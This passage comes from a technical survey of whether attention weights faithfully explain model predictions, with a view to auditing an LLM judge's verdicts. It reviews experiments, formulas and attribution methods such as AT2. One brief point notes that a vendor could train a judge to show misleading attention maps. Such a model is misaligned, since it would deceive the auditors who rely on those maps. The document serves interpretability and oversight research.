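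Their more philosophical objection was that attention can explain a prediction without being the only possible explanation. Other sets of weights may lead to the same prediction, but that does not make the explanation given by the weights the model used false. Some applied work has taken up this view. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as a useful explanation, and supports it by deleting the most attended sentences and checking whether the prediction changes. The deletions provide the evidence that the prediction depends on those sentences, while attention only selects which ones to delete.

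To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole new models to imitate an original model's predictions with different attention. Training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. The first term is the difference between their predicted probabilities, the second is a measure of how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards the difference in attention.

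On film reviews, one new model reached an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 from the original with no loss of performance. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. A larger $\lambda$ raised the divergence to 0.691, almost the maximum, and F1 fell only to 0.888. Changing attention had a larger effect on diabetes detection, as it had in Jain and Wallace's experiments. At a divergence of 0.646, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690.

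These results support Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that attention is often easy to manipulate, though they think the earlier search considerably exaggerated how easy it is. On some tasks, two models can be about equally accurate while their attention highlights almost entirely different words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed some checks to make before interpreting a model's attention. One is to train a version with equal weights on every word, to see whether the model needs attention at all. For news articles this lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets. For diabetes it lowered F1 by about 0.07. Another check is to retrain the model from different random starting points and see how much its attention varies when no one is trying to change it. Across eight such runs, attention on short film-review sentences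 was quite stable, but attention on records without diabetes varied a lot. Similarly, when a vendor retrains a judge, its attention map may change even if its scores do not.

In their most original check, they took the weights from one model and imposed them on a much simpler network that scores each word without seeing its context. If the weights pick out useful words, the simple network should perform better. These are its F1 scores:

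| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights were better guides than equal weights on all four tasks. The deliberately different weights were much worse than the original ones on three tasks. They were just as good on anemia, but there the training had also moved attention less from the original. Ordinary attention therefore isn't arbitrary, because it favours words that are useful for the task. But the check measures how much the weights help a different model. The LSTM trained to attend differently made accurate predictions on long film reviews even though its weights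 were poor guides. An auditor therefore can't infer from useful-looking weights that a judge's verdict depended on the highlighted words.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suggested that the mismatch arises because training a model only to predict a label does nothing to keep each word's vector close to the word itself. They tried several remedies, such as penalising the distance between the two. They also argued that it is a good sign if changing the attention weights changes the prediction, since fewer attention patterns are then compatible with the original prediction.

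### Raising or lowering the score

Attention weights are never negative, so a large weight cannot show whether a token made an output more or less likely. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanations get this direction wrong. For each input, they removed the token to which an explanation gave the largest score in absolute value and recorded the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the token had a positive score but confidence rose without it, they counted a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a token because removal can produce unnatural inputs.

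For raw attention, the violation rate was 31% on Yelp reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient reduced these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Liu and colleagues also tried multiplying by only the gradient's sign, which keeps the same token ranked highest but indicates the direction of its effect. This reduced the rates only to 16%, 18% and 27%. Much of the full method's advantage must therefore come from choosing a different token, one whose weight the output is more sensitive to.

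Attention weights don't show whether content raised or lowered the score, which could be a serious problem for the summary judge. Suppose the judge returns a 2 and the revenue figure has the largest attention weight. The judge may have detected the discrepancy and lowered the score. Or it may have counted the presence of a revenue figure as good coverage and raised the score, while the clumsy style lowered it by more. The attention map could be the same in both cases. It might still be one explanation of where the judge got information, but an explanation of a low score has to identify something that lowered it.

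When Liu and colleagues added layers to their models, violations also became more common for almost every explanation method they tried. Violations may therefore be common in evaluators with dozens of layers, although the added layers were not transformer layers.

### What the mathematics shows

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out how attention relates to other explanations in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. It resembles a transformer with one attention layer of $K$ heads, and it reads its output from one position. Its score is

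$$f(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_t \alpha_t^{(i)}\, W^{(i)} v_t^{(i)},$$

where $v_t^{(i)}$ is token $t$'s value vector in head $i$ and $W^{(i)}$ is the part of the final layer that reads that head. A token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by $W v_t$, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. An attention map leaves this number out.

Suppose the model has one head, which gives 0.50 of its attention to the company's name, 0.10 to the revenue figure and 0.40 to the rest of the text. If the values of $W v_t$ are 0, −3 and 1, in the same order, the contributions are 0, −0.3 and 0.4. The name contributes nothing despite getting the most attention, and only the revenue figure, which gets the least, lowers the score.

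With one head, the gradient of the score with respect to token $t$'s input vector is

$$\alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top W^\top + \frac{W(v_t - \bar{v})}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^\top q \right],$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $q$ is the query, $d$ is the length of the key vectors and $\bar{v}$ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors. The first term inside the brackets covers the change in the token's value, and the second covers the change in its share of attention. Because $\alpha_t$ multiplies both terms, gradients partly follow attention in this model. That may help explain why Jain and Wallace found much better agreement with their simpler encoder. But the expression in brackets differs between tokens, and attention alone doesn't reveal it.

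Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. For a long text without repeated words, a word's LIME score in this model is approximately

$$\frac{3}{2K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} W^{(i)}\left(\alpha_t^{(i)} v_t^{(i)} - \tilde{\alpha}_t^{(i)} \tilde{v}_t^{(i)}\right),$$

where the terms with a tilde are the weight and value that an unknown-word marker would have in the same position. LIME therefore takes the final layer into account, as gradients do, but its result also depends on the marker.

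In one example from Lopardo and colleagues, a model assessed the sentiment of a review. Attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods did. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and one gradient method showed that it made a positive assessment less likely. They conclude that gradient and perturbation methods give more useful explanations than attention alone.

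Their formulas describe a model with only one layer, no residual stream and no feed-forward layers, so they don't apply directly to a real judge. But in larger models, too, a heavily attended token can contribute nothing to the output, since later layers may discard what a head retrieved.

### From small classifiers to transformer evaluators

A transformer depends on attention much more than an LSTM classifier does. The LSTM moves information between words before its attention layer runs, so giving every word equal weight barely hurts performance on some tasks. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions. If every head in the summary judge gave every token the same weight, the judge probably could not compare the two revenue figures at all. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, use this dependence to argue that attention must have some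 explanatory role in transformers, since otherwise they would do no better than their feed-forward layers alone.

That argument holds for attention as a whole, but an auditor reads particular weights. In a judge with over a thousand heads, information about the revenue figure may reach the verdict by many routes, so changing one head's weights may have no effect. Lopardo and colleagues cite work on matching nested brackets in which a transformer remained highly accurate even though one layer's attention pattern was nearly random.

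More recent experiments have changed attention directly in language models. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. The average weight on these tokens rose by 16–24%, but the models did not get better at using earlier context. The bonus had no effect on GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model, and its mixed effects on OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. There was some preliminary evidence that it harmed the larger Llama model. Dangal and Shakya conclude that attention strength mostly describes these models' behaviour without controlling it.

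The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the smaller Llama model, a 24% rise was from 0.0112 to 0.0139, which is small in absolute terms. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. The test also used prepositions and commas, so its results may have little bearing on a revenue figure.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) intervenes more forcefully by setting selected heads' attention between related tokens to 0.99, then measures the change in translation accuracy. In both Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B, some of these interventions reduced accuracy sharply, so making a head attend to relevant tokens can make the output worse.

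A model's behaviour can also differ when its attention is similar. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases in which a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases in which it used the word anyway. Among the cases where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. An auditor who relied on these averages could not have told whether the model had obeyed, although averaging over heads could hide an individual head that behaved differently.

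None of these experiments used an evaluator, and how well their results apply to one may depend on the type of verdict. Checking one revenue figure is like detecting diabetes, where a few words determined the answer and changing the attention usually changed the prediction. Scoring overall quality is more like judging the sentiment of a long review, where evidence is spread throughout the text and the attention weights were easy to replace without changing the prediction. Attention is probably more informative for narrow factual verdicts, but an auditor would need to confirm this for the particular judge. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes a similar view of the dispute, arguing that observing a pattern does not prove the output needed it, so researchers should test heads by removing them.

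### When other attention patterns matter to a certificate

Suppose the judge returns a 2, and an auditor finds other attention patterns that also produce a 2. Some of these alternatives are harmless, and Tutek and Šnajder point out that moving attention within the same set of words produces infinitely many of them. For example, if one pattern gives more weight to "4.2" and another to "million", both point to the passage that the auditor marked.

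Naim and Asher describe another harmless case, in which a text contains several clues, any one of which is enough for the verdict. If the source document gives the revenue in both a sentence and a table, a judge could attend to either and still catch the error. The auditor should then mark both places and claim only that the verdict depended on at least one of them.

Alternatives also matter little if the claim is only about what happened in one run. If a head took information from the revenue sentence, it did so even if it could have taken the same information from elsewhere. Attention can be *an* explanation in this sense. It might support the modest claim that information was transmitted, provided the auditor also checks the value vectors and traces the information to the verdict.

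If an attention pattern with no weight on either revenue figure produces the same verdict of 2, the verdict did not require the attention that the auditor was going to cite as proof. The verdict may still have depended on the figures. Jain and Wallace left the word vectors unchanged when they replaced the weights, and in a judge, the vectors at other positions may already encode the discrepancy. To test whether the verdict depends on the revenue figure, the auditor has to change the figure in the source.

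A certificate that the score rested on the figures and not on the summary's style has to rule out style, so it needs something close to *the* explanation of the score. An attention pattern concentrated on the figures can't support that claim if another pattern, concentrated on the style, fits the verdict equally well. The trained alternatives of Wiegreffe and Pinter also raise a practical concern, because a vendor could choose between two equally accurate judges and offer the one with the more reassuring attention maps, or even train a judge to display misleading attention. A good accuracy record therefore doesn't show that the maps are trustworthy.

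Some of the ambiguity can be removed mathematically. Brunner and colleagues proved that different weights can give the same output, but *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that their proof ignores how the model computes the weights. The paper adds that the size of the key vectors also affects whether the output determines the weights. Naim and Asher instead project all the sets of weights that give the same output onto a single set that still sums to 1. They state that the projected weights are never negative, but this is false in a small example. If three tokens have single-number values of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the projected weights are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Because one of them is negative, an auditor could not read them as shares of attention.

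Even a unique attention pattern for each verdict could fail Janssen's criterion, because the same pattern may arise whether or not the verdict depends on the figure. In Lopardo and colleagues' model, two judges could both give the figure an attention weight of 0.10 and differ only in the final layer, with $W v_t$ equal to −3 in one and 0 in the other. Their attention maps would be identical, but the figure would lower the first judge's score by 0.3 and contribute nothing to the second's.

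## Comparing attention on the right content with the verdict

Since 2025, several teams have tested attention on models much closer to those an auditor would face. They asked questions whose relevant content was known, measured how much attention the models gave that content, and checked the answers. Most teams used vision-language models, which read images as well as text, because annotators can draw a box around the part of an image that answers a question. These models divide an image into patches and turn each patch into a token, so researchers can add up the attention on a boxed region as they would for a sentence.

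### Wrong answers with attention on the evidence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used VisualCOT, a dataset of questions about images in which people had marked the evidence regions. Their main tasks involved reading text in an image, such as an entry on a receipt. For each layer, they averaged the attention weights over all heads and compared attention on the evidence patches with attention on the rest of the image. Attention in the early layers had no clear focus. In the deeper layers, the evidence got much more attention than other patches, even when the model answered wrongly.

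Liu and colleagues measured how well attention located the evidence using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evidence patch gets more attention than a randomly chosen other patch. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Attention averaged over the later half of the layers scored between 0.66 and 0.80 in six models. They raised this to between 0.79 and 0.85 by using about 100 annotated examples to choose the best tenth of the layers and by cleaning up isolated peaks.

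They then darkened the parts of each image that had received little attention and asked the question again. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 5.7 percentage points on average, which suggests that the models had been underusing evidence they had already located. But extracting attention from four of the models caused memory problems, so those four received images highlighted according to a different model's attention. Their gains show only that highlighting helps, not that they had located the evidence themselves.

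Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, used a task closer to the summary judge's, with written passages turned into images of text. In four vision-language models, attention from the last token of the question to the evidence rose sharply from the middle layers onward. This attention was almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones, and the modest gap was clearest in two closely related models.

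Zeng and colleagues also reprinted the annotated evidence at 1.5 times its original size and asked one model 1,000 questions again. Its accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. Of all the questions, 21.9% went from wrong to right and 5.5% from right to wrong. About two thirds of the initially wrong answers stayed wrong. They conclude that the model had found the evidence without using it properly. In some cases, though, the model may have attended to the right words but been unable to read them, which larger type would fix. A judge that receives ordinary text doesn't have that problem, so part of this failure may not apply to it.

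Both studies report averages over heads and over many questions. Even where average attention on the evidence was high among wrong answers, it could still have been low in many individual cases. The results show that attention on the evidence doesn't guarantee a right answer, but an auditor can't get an error rate from them.

Attention is somewhat related to accuracy. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) provides the best evidence, from 126,473 retrieval trials in which language models had to find a fact among filler text. Attention on the fact explained 35–58% of the variation in how much worse the models did, while the length of the text explained only 2–8%. The fact's share of attention fell from 0.51–0.77 in short texts to 0.17–0.31 when the filler contained competing material. One small model kept working until its attention on the fact had fallen by about half, then failed abruptly.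 But in texts with no competing material, attention explained only 2–10% of the variation.

*Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, found a modest correlation of 0.34 between attention to the correct option and answering correctly. When models were right, they attended much more to the correct option than to the others. When they were wrong, their attention to the option they chose did not differ significantly from their attention to the correct one, so average attention would not have revealed which option the model had picked.

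A sharp fall in attention may therefore be a useful warning, particularly if the source document contains several similar figures, such as revenue for different years. An auditor could compare the attention on "4.2 million" in the full document with the attention it gets in a short extract. High attention on the figure is less informative, because it is often present when models fail.

### Attention for the wrong purpose

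A model can also attend to the right words because it is answering a different question from the one it was asked. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight language models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, even if X is false. For 500 false claims, they measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers.

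In all ten models, this share was higher when the model answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. In the largest Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters, the average was 0.071 for wrong answers and 0.038 for right ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.016 for wrong answers and 0.011 for right ones, although that model made only 23 errors. Longer claims receive more attention, but the same nine differences remained significant after Nguyen and Salim controlled for length.

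Their explanation is that the models checked whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. When a model checked the facts in its written reasoning, it answered correctly on 25.1% of false claims, compared with 75.8% when it didn't. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for verbs such as "believe" and "think".

The extra attention seems to be mostly a symptom of this confusion. When Nguyen and Salim reduced attention to the claim while the model wrote its answer, accuracy clearly improved only in Llama 3.1 8B, from 73.9% to 82.4%. It barely changed in eight other models and fell in one. Information from the claim could still reach the answer through other tokens in the prompt, so the test does not rule out a larger causal role for the extra attention.

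A judge could make a similar mistake. When asked whether a summary agrees with its source, it might compare the summary's figure of "2.4 million" with what it learned about the company in training. It would then attend heavily to that figure while ignoring the source.

### Information that arrives but isn't used

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, looked for correct information inside models that had given the wrong output. A typical prompt sets one key to "apple", adds filler, sets a second key to "banana", adds more filler and asks for the value of the first key. The values came from a list of about 50 words. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right only 20% of the time. On trials where it output the wrong word from the list, a linear probe on the vector in the final layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2%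 by chance.

With 512 tokens of filler, the model never answered correctly and the probe's accuracy fell to 39%. On a harder task, which asked for the first of several values given to the same key, the probe's accuracy was 35% at the shorter distance and 12% at the longer one. The model probably made some errors because it lost the information, not only because it failed to use it.

Karim and colleagues used activation patching to find where the models lost the correct word. They copied internal values from runs on easier prompts into runs where the model failed, then checked which values changed the output. In three model families, late attention layers tended to restore the correct word, while late feed-forward layers tended to corrupt it. An attention record would not show that corruption. However, the prompts were artificial and the models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters. Karim and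 colleagues leave open whether the same happens when models answer questions about real documents.

A model can also attend to the right content too late for it to affect the answer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, placed false claims inside routine requests. For example, a user writing a literature review asks for the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, although the car launched in 2012. Eight models that corrected such claims when shown them alone went along with 19% to 90% of them inside a request.

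For Qwen3.5-9B, Chen and colleagues analysed 134 false claims that the model corrected when they were stated alone but accepted when they appeared in a request. They measured attention from the last token of the prompt to the claim, averaged over heads, relative to an even spread. In the early layers, the claim got about 0.6 times as much attention inside a request as alone. In the late layers, it got 2 to 2.3 times as much. By then, the vectors at the last position had separated into two groups, one for each kind of prompt. Chen and colleagues infer that the model settles on its response in the middle layers and attends to the claim again only afterwards.

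An experiment on 20 of the claims supports this timing. Adding a vector at layer 11 that pushed the model toward correcting errors led it to correct 50% of them, compared with 10% at layer 27 and 5% at layer 31. The attention comparison is less convincing because every prompt in one group contained task instructions that the other group lacked, and this added text alone could have changed both the vectors and the attention. The attention score also divides the claim's share of attention by the share it would get if attention were spread evenly, so longer prompts score higher unless the claim's raw share shrinks in proportion.

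*The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of timing more directly. In six vision-language models, the researchers removed the image's contribution at one layer at a time, scaled every edit to the same size, and measured how much the model's output changed. In each model, the edits had little effect after a certain layer, which was between about a third and five eighths of the way through. On 72 questions not used to find this boundary, edits before it changed the output 14 to 26 times as much as edits after it.

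In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the boundary was at layer 12 of 32. Liu and colleagues saw attention concentrate on the evidence in roughly layers 16 to 26 of the same model. The layers with the most reassuring attention maps may therefore come after the image has had most of its influence on the answer. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which late layers still attended to a bowl that the question asked about. They also examined 300 questions in each of four models and found no stable rule for telling from attention when an answer needed correcting. The boundary applies only to the kind of edit they tested, and other edits could still have an effect in later layers.

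### A decision model that detects defects without attending to them

An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and reject a verdict that did depend on the right content. Lee (2026), in *Deciding Without Pointing*, found a clear example in Clef-flash, a decision model from Cloudflare. The model judges whether a photographed product has a defect, with the options "true" and "false". Lee tested it on MVTec AD, a public set of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, with masks showing where each defect is. Clef-flash gave a defective item a higher probability of having a defect than a normal item of the same kind about 92% of the time.

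Clef-flash combines a 9-billion-parameter language model with a small decision head that has its own attention layers. Lee recorded the head's attention to the image on 1,258 photographs of defective items. Attention that showed where the model had found the defect should rank defective pixels above normal ones. The head's map had an average AUROC of 0.391, which is worse than chance. A map taken from another photograph of the same product scored 0.561, and a map that always pointed to the centre of the image scored 0.760, because defects tend to be near the middle.

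In most images where the model detected a defect, its decision depended on the defect region, although an auditor who saw only the head's map might conclude that the model was ignoring the defects. Lee tested this by dividing each image into an 8-by-8 grid and replacing blocks with matching blocks from a photograph of a normal item. Replacing all the blocks that contained the defect reversed the decision in 76.2% of the images where the model had detected one, while replacing the same number of random blocks elsewhere reversed it in only 3.4%.

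The architecture explains how both results can be true. The backbone turns the photograph into 256 image tokens and places them before the text of the request. As it processes the question and the options, it draws information from the image into the vectors at those later positions. The head then computes a score for each option, which can be written in simplified form as

$$s_k = a_k + g\,m_k.$$

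Here $a_k$ comes from a few summary vectors representing the question, the options and the last token, while $m_k$ comes from the head's own attention over everything the backbone produced, including the image tokens. The gate $g$, a number the model learned in training, makes the contribution of $m_k$ very small. Suppose the summary vectors give "true" a lead of 1.5 over "false", the head's attention adds a lead of 0.4, and the gate is 0.01. The total lead is 1.504, so removing the head's attention would have almost no effect.

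Lee confirmed this by hiding all 256 image tokens from the head's attention, which changed none of the decisions. In another test, replacing the 32 positions the head attended to most changed the gap between the two scores by only 0.005 more than replacing 32 random positions. The head's map accurately recorded a computation that hardly affected the decisions, because the information about the defect had already reached the summary vectors.

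Lee could not explain why the head's map was worse than chance rather than merely uninformative. The map scored below chance for eight of the 15 products and above chance for one, with no clear result for the rest. Inverting the map isn't a solution, because in a larger version of the model, Clef 27B, the head's map scored 0.549, which is slightly better than chance but still much worse than always pointing to the centre.

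The backbone's attention was a much better guide to the defects. Averaged over its heads and its eight full-attention layers, attention from the question to the image scored 0.863. But this depended heavily on the request. Lee kept the photographs the same and changed only the text:

| Request | Backbone's map | Head's map |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection request asking about defects | 0.862 | 0.38–0.39 |
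| Same context, asking whether the image shows the product | 0.708 | 0.38–0.39 |
| Same context, asking whether the image is in colour | 0.613 | 0.38–0.39 |
| No inspection context, asking whether the image shows the product | 0.271 | 0.38–0.39 |
| No inspection context, asking whether the image is in colour | 0.314 | 0.38–0.39 |

These scores come from about 70% of the images, which is why the first one differs slightly from 0.863. Every changed request produced a worse map than a baseline that always points to the centre. Some change in the map is reasonable, since a model doesn't need to find a scratch to tell whether a photograph is in colour. But an auditor has to record attention under the exact request used for the verdict, because different wording may produce a different map.

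Even the backbone's good map did not show what the decision depended on. For each image, Lee ranked the blocks by how much replacing each one reduced the model's lead for "true", then compared this ranking with the attention maps. The average rank correlation was −0.016 for the head's map and 0.030 for the backbone's. Lee also retrained the head to attend to artificial defects. This raised the AUROC of the head's map to about 0.89 but did not make the map detectably more faithful to the head's decisions, since the correlation was still only 0.002.

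The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the effect of replacing a single block was a noisy measure. It scored only 0.630 when used as a map of the defect. If a defect covers several blocks, the model may still detect it after one is replaced. The case against the head's map doesn't rely on these correlations, since hiding the image from the head tested its role directly. It is less certain whether the backbone's map is faithful.

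A model's attention to the right content and its dependence on that content can improve together. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained to attend to marked evidence. The paper notes that better-aligned attention does not by itself show that the model relies on the evidence, so it compares hiding the evidence with hiding a region of the same size and shape elsewhere. After training, hiding the evidence turned more correct answers into wrong ones, while hiding the other region had little effect.

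Lee's study covers one family of models and mainly one set of photographs, which the models may have seen in training. The effect of replacing single blocks varied between products, and for cable and grid it was the opposite of what was expected. Lee's controls make it unlikely that the model was only reacting to the edits, but they don't exclude a response to unfamiliar patterns that aren't defects. The attention maps are averaged over heads because individual heads gave numerically unstable results on different machines, but averaging could hide a head that does follow the defect. Cheng and colleagues studied text decision models, where attention can retrieve the evidence even when the decision is wrong. In their fitted combination of heads, heads with negative weights accounted for 43–47% of the total absolute weight, so some heads apparently point away from the evidence.

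A decision model that reads its scores directly from the last position has no separate head that could mislead an auditor in this way. But an auditor who checks attention only at that position can still miss figures that the model compared earlier in the prompt.

### How much a positive result should change an auditor's mind

Most of these studies compare right answers with wrong ones, while an auditor needs to compare verdicts that depended on the content with verdicts that did not. Whether an answer is right doesn't establish whether it depended on the content. High attention to the right content among wrong answers is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure how often an attention check passes verdicts that didn't depend on that content.

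An invented example shows why that rate matters so much. Suppose an auditor starts out 60% confident that the judge's score depended on the revenue figures. The auditor's check is positive if the figures receive more than a fixed amount of attention. In earlier tests, the check was positive for 85% of verdicts that depended on the marked content and 70% of those that did not. If it is positive for this verdict, the probability of dependence becomes

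$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.85}{0.60 \times 0.85 + 0.40 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.51}{0.79} \approx 0.65.$$

A large majority of dependent verdicts passed the check, but a pass raises the auditor's confidence that a verdict is dependent only from 60% to about 65%. If only 5% of independent verdicts had passed, a pass would have raised it to 0.51/0.53, or about 96%.

The ratio of the two rates, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. It is 0.85/0.70, or about 1.2, in the first case and 0.85/0.05, or 17, in the second. Multiplying the odds of dependence before the check by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and rise to about 1.8 in the first case and 25.5 in the second.

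A negative result from the weaker check would also be weak evidence. It would reduce the auditor's confidence from 60% to about 43%, which is not enough to conclude that the judge ignored the figures.

Repeating a weak check on ten heads may add little evidence, because heads in the same run respond to the same text and often attend to the same tokens. Ten positive results would raise an auditor's confidence to about 91% if each provided independent evidence. But if all ten heads attend to numbers whatever the judge does with them, the other nine results add almost nothing to the first.

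Making the check more sensitive would not help much. If it passed every verdict that depended on the marked content but still passed 70% of those that did not, a pass would raise confidence that a verdict depended on the content only to about 68%. Halving this false-pass rate to 35%, with the check still passing 85% of dependent verdicts, would raise confidence to about 78%. To measure the false-pass rate, the auditor needs verdicts known not to have depended on the marked content.

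## Fitting attention to the effect of deleting content

Most attention maps in those experiments treated all heads alike or used layers and heads picked by a researcher. An auditor could instead learn how much to rely on each head by deleting passages from many documents, measuring how each deletion changes the model's output, and finding the combination of heads that best predicts the changes. This method offers the strongest technical case for using attention, because it is trained to predict a form of dependence rather than human judgments of relevance.

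### From deletions to scores

The simplest measure of a passage's effect is its leave-one-out score. If $\hat a$ is the model's verdict on the full input $x$, the score of passage $u_j$ is

$$d_j = p(\hat a \mid x) - p(\hat a \mid x \setminus u_j),$$

where $x \setminus u_j$ is the input without that passage. Suppose the judge gives the summary a 2 with probability 0.80. Without the revenue sentence in the source, the probability falls to 0.45, and without a sentence about the company's head office it falls to 0.79. The leave-one-out scores are 0.35 and 0.01. A negative score would mean that the passage had made a 2 less likely. A document with 36 passages needs 37 runs of the judge, and single deletions can miss evidence that appears twice.

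*ContextCite* (2024) removes many passages at once. It reruns the model on random subsets of the passages and fits a linear surrogate, a simple formula that approximates how the model behaves on that one text:

$$\ln\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ is kept and 0 if it is deleted, and $p(v)$ is the probability of the original output given the remaining passages. The left side of the equation, called the logit, stretches probabilities near 0 and 1, which suits a linear formula better. The fitted number $w_i$ is passage $i$'s score. Since models often rely on only a few passages, the fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero. But every new text needs a new surrogate, and Cheng and colleagues used 128 subsets per question in their tests.

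### How AT2 learns which heads to use

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replaced these separate fits with one formula that works on any text. Their method, AT2, computes each passage's score from the attention it receives:

$$w_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i).$$

$A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to passage $i$, summed over the passage's tokens and averaged over the positions where the model produces its output. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ determines how much that head counts. Qwen3-8B would have 1,152 coefficients, the same for every document.

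Suppose a model has two heads. The first gives the revenue sentence 0.20 of its attention and the company's name 0.05, while the second gives them 0.10 and 0.60. The name has the higher average attention, at 0.325 against 0.15 for the revenue sentence. If training has set the two heads' coefficients to 3 and −0.5, the revenue sentence scores 0.55 and the name scores −0.15.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and let the model respond to each. They then hid random parts of each input 32 times. Each token had a one-in-two chance of being hidden, which they did by blocking attention to it in every layer. After each ablation they recorded the new probability of a sentence from the original response. Training minimised

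$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} \text{Corr}\big(\text{predicted effects},\ \text{actual logits}\big)_e,$$

where the correlation for example $e$ runs over its 32 ablations, and each prediction is the sum of the scores of whatever remained. The coefficients started out equal, so the method began as average attention and improved from there. The ablations cost about 64,000 runs of the model, but new texts need no further ablations. Even when the software had not stored the attention weights, recomputing them and applying the coefficients took less than half as long as one ordinary run.

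Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores with two measures. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the log-probability of the output when the $k$ highest-scoring passages are missing:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \ln p(Y \mid X) - \ln p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k).$$

If removing five passages cuts the probability of output $Y$ from 0.80 to 0.20, the log-probability drops by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A method whose chosen passages cause a larger drop when removed has found passages that matter more to the output.

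The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, covers the other passages too. It takes new random subsets of the input, adds up the scores of the passages in each, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the output's actual probabilities given those subsets. An LDS of 1 means that the sums rank the subsets in the same order as the actual probabilities.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, with 400 examples from each. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients. It did about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each text, which needed at least 32 extra runs to match it. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned on a general instruction-following dataset worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

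AT2 could also be useful for LLM judges that reason before they score. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, it predicted how hiding parts of the model's written reasoning would affect its final response. An auditor could use it to find which reasoning step a judge's score relied on, and then trace that step back to the source document.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 ignores interactions between tokens. That is a problem for the summary judge, because the error is a mismatch between two figures. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be 1 when the source's figure and the summary's figure are present. The judge can detect the mismatch only if both are, so the signal is $v_1 v_2$. If each figure has a one-in-two chance of staying in, the best linear approximation is

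$$v_1 v_2 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}v_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_2 - \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Each figure gets a score of ½. But two copies of the same fact would also get ½ each if either copy alone were enough for the verdict, so the scores don't show whether the judge compared the two figures.

Another limitation is that a model attends to whatever helps it assign probabilities to all the possible answers, not only the one it gives. If a judge gives similar probabilities to scores of 2 and 4, it may attend to evidence for both.

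### Adapting the method to decision models

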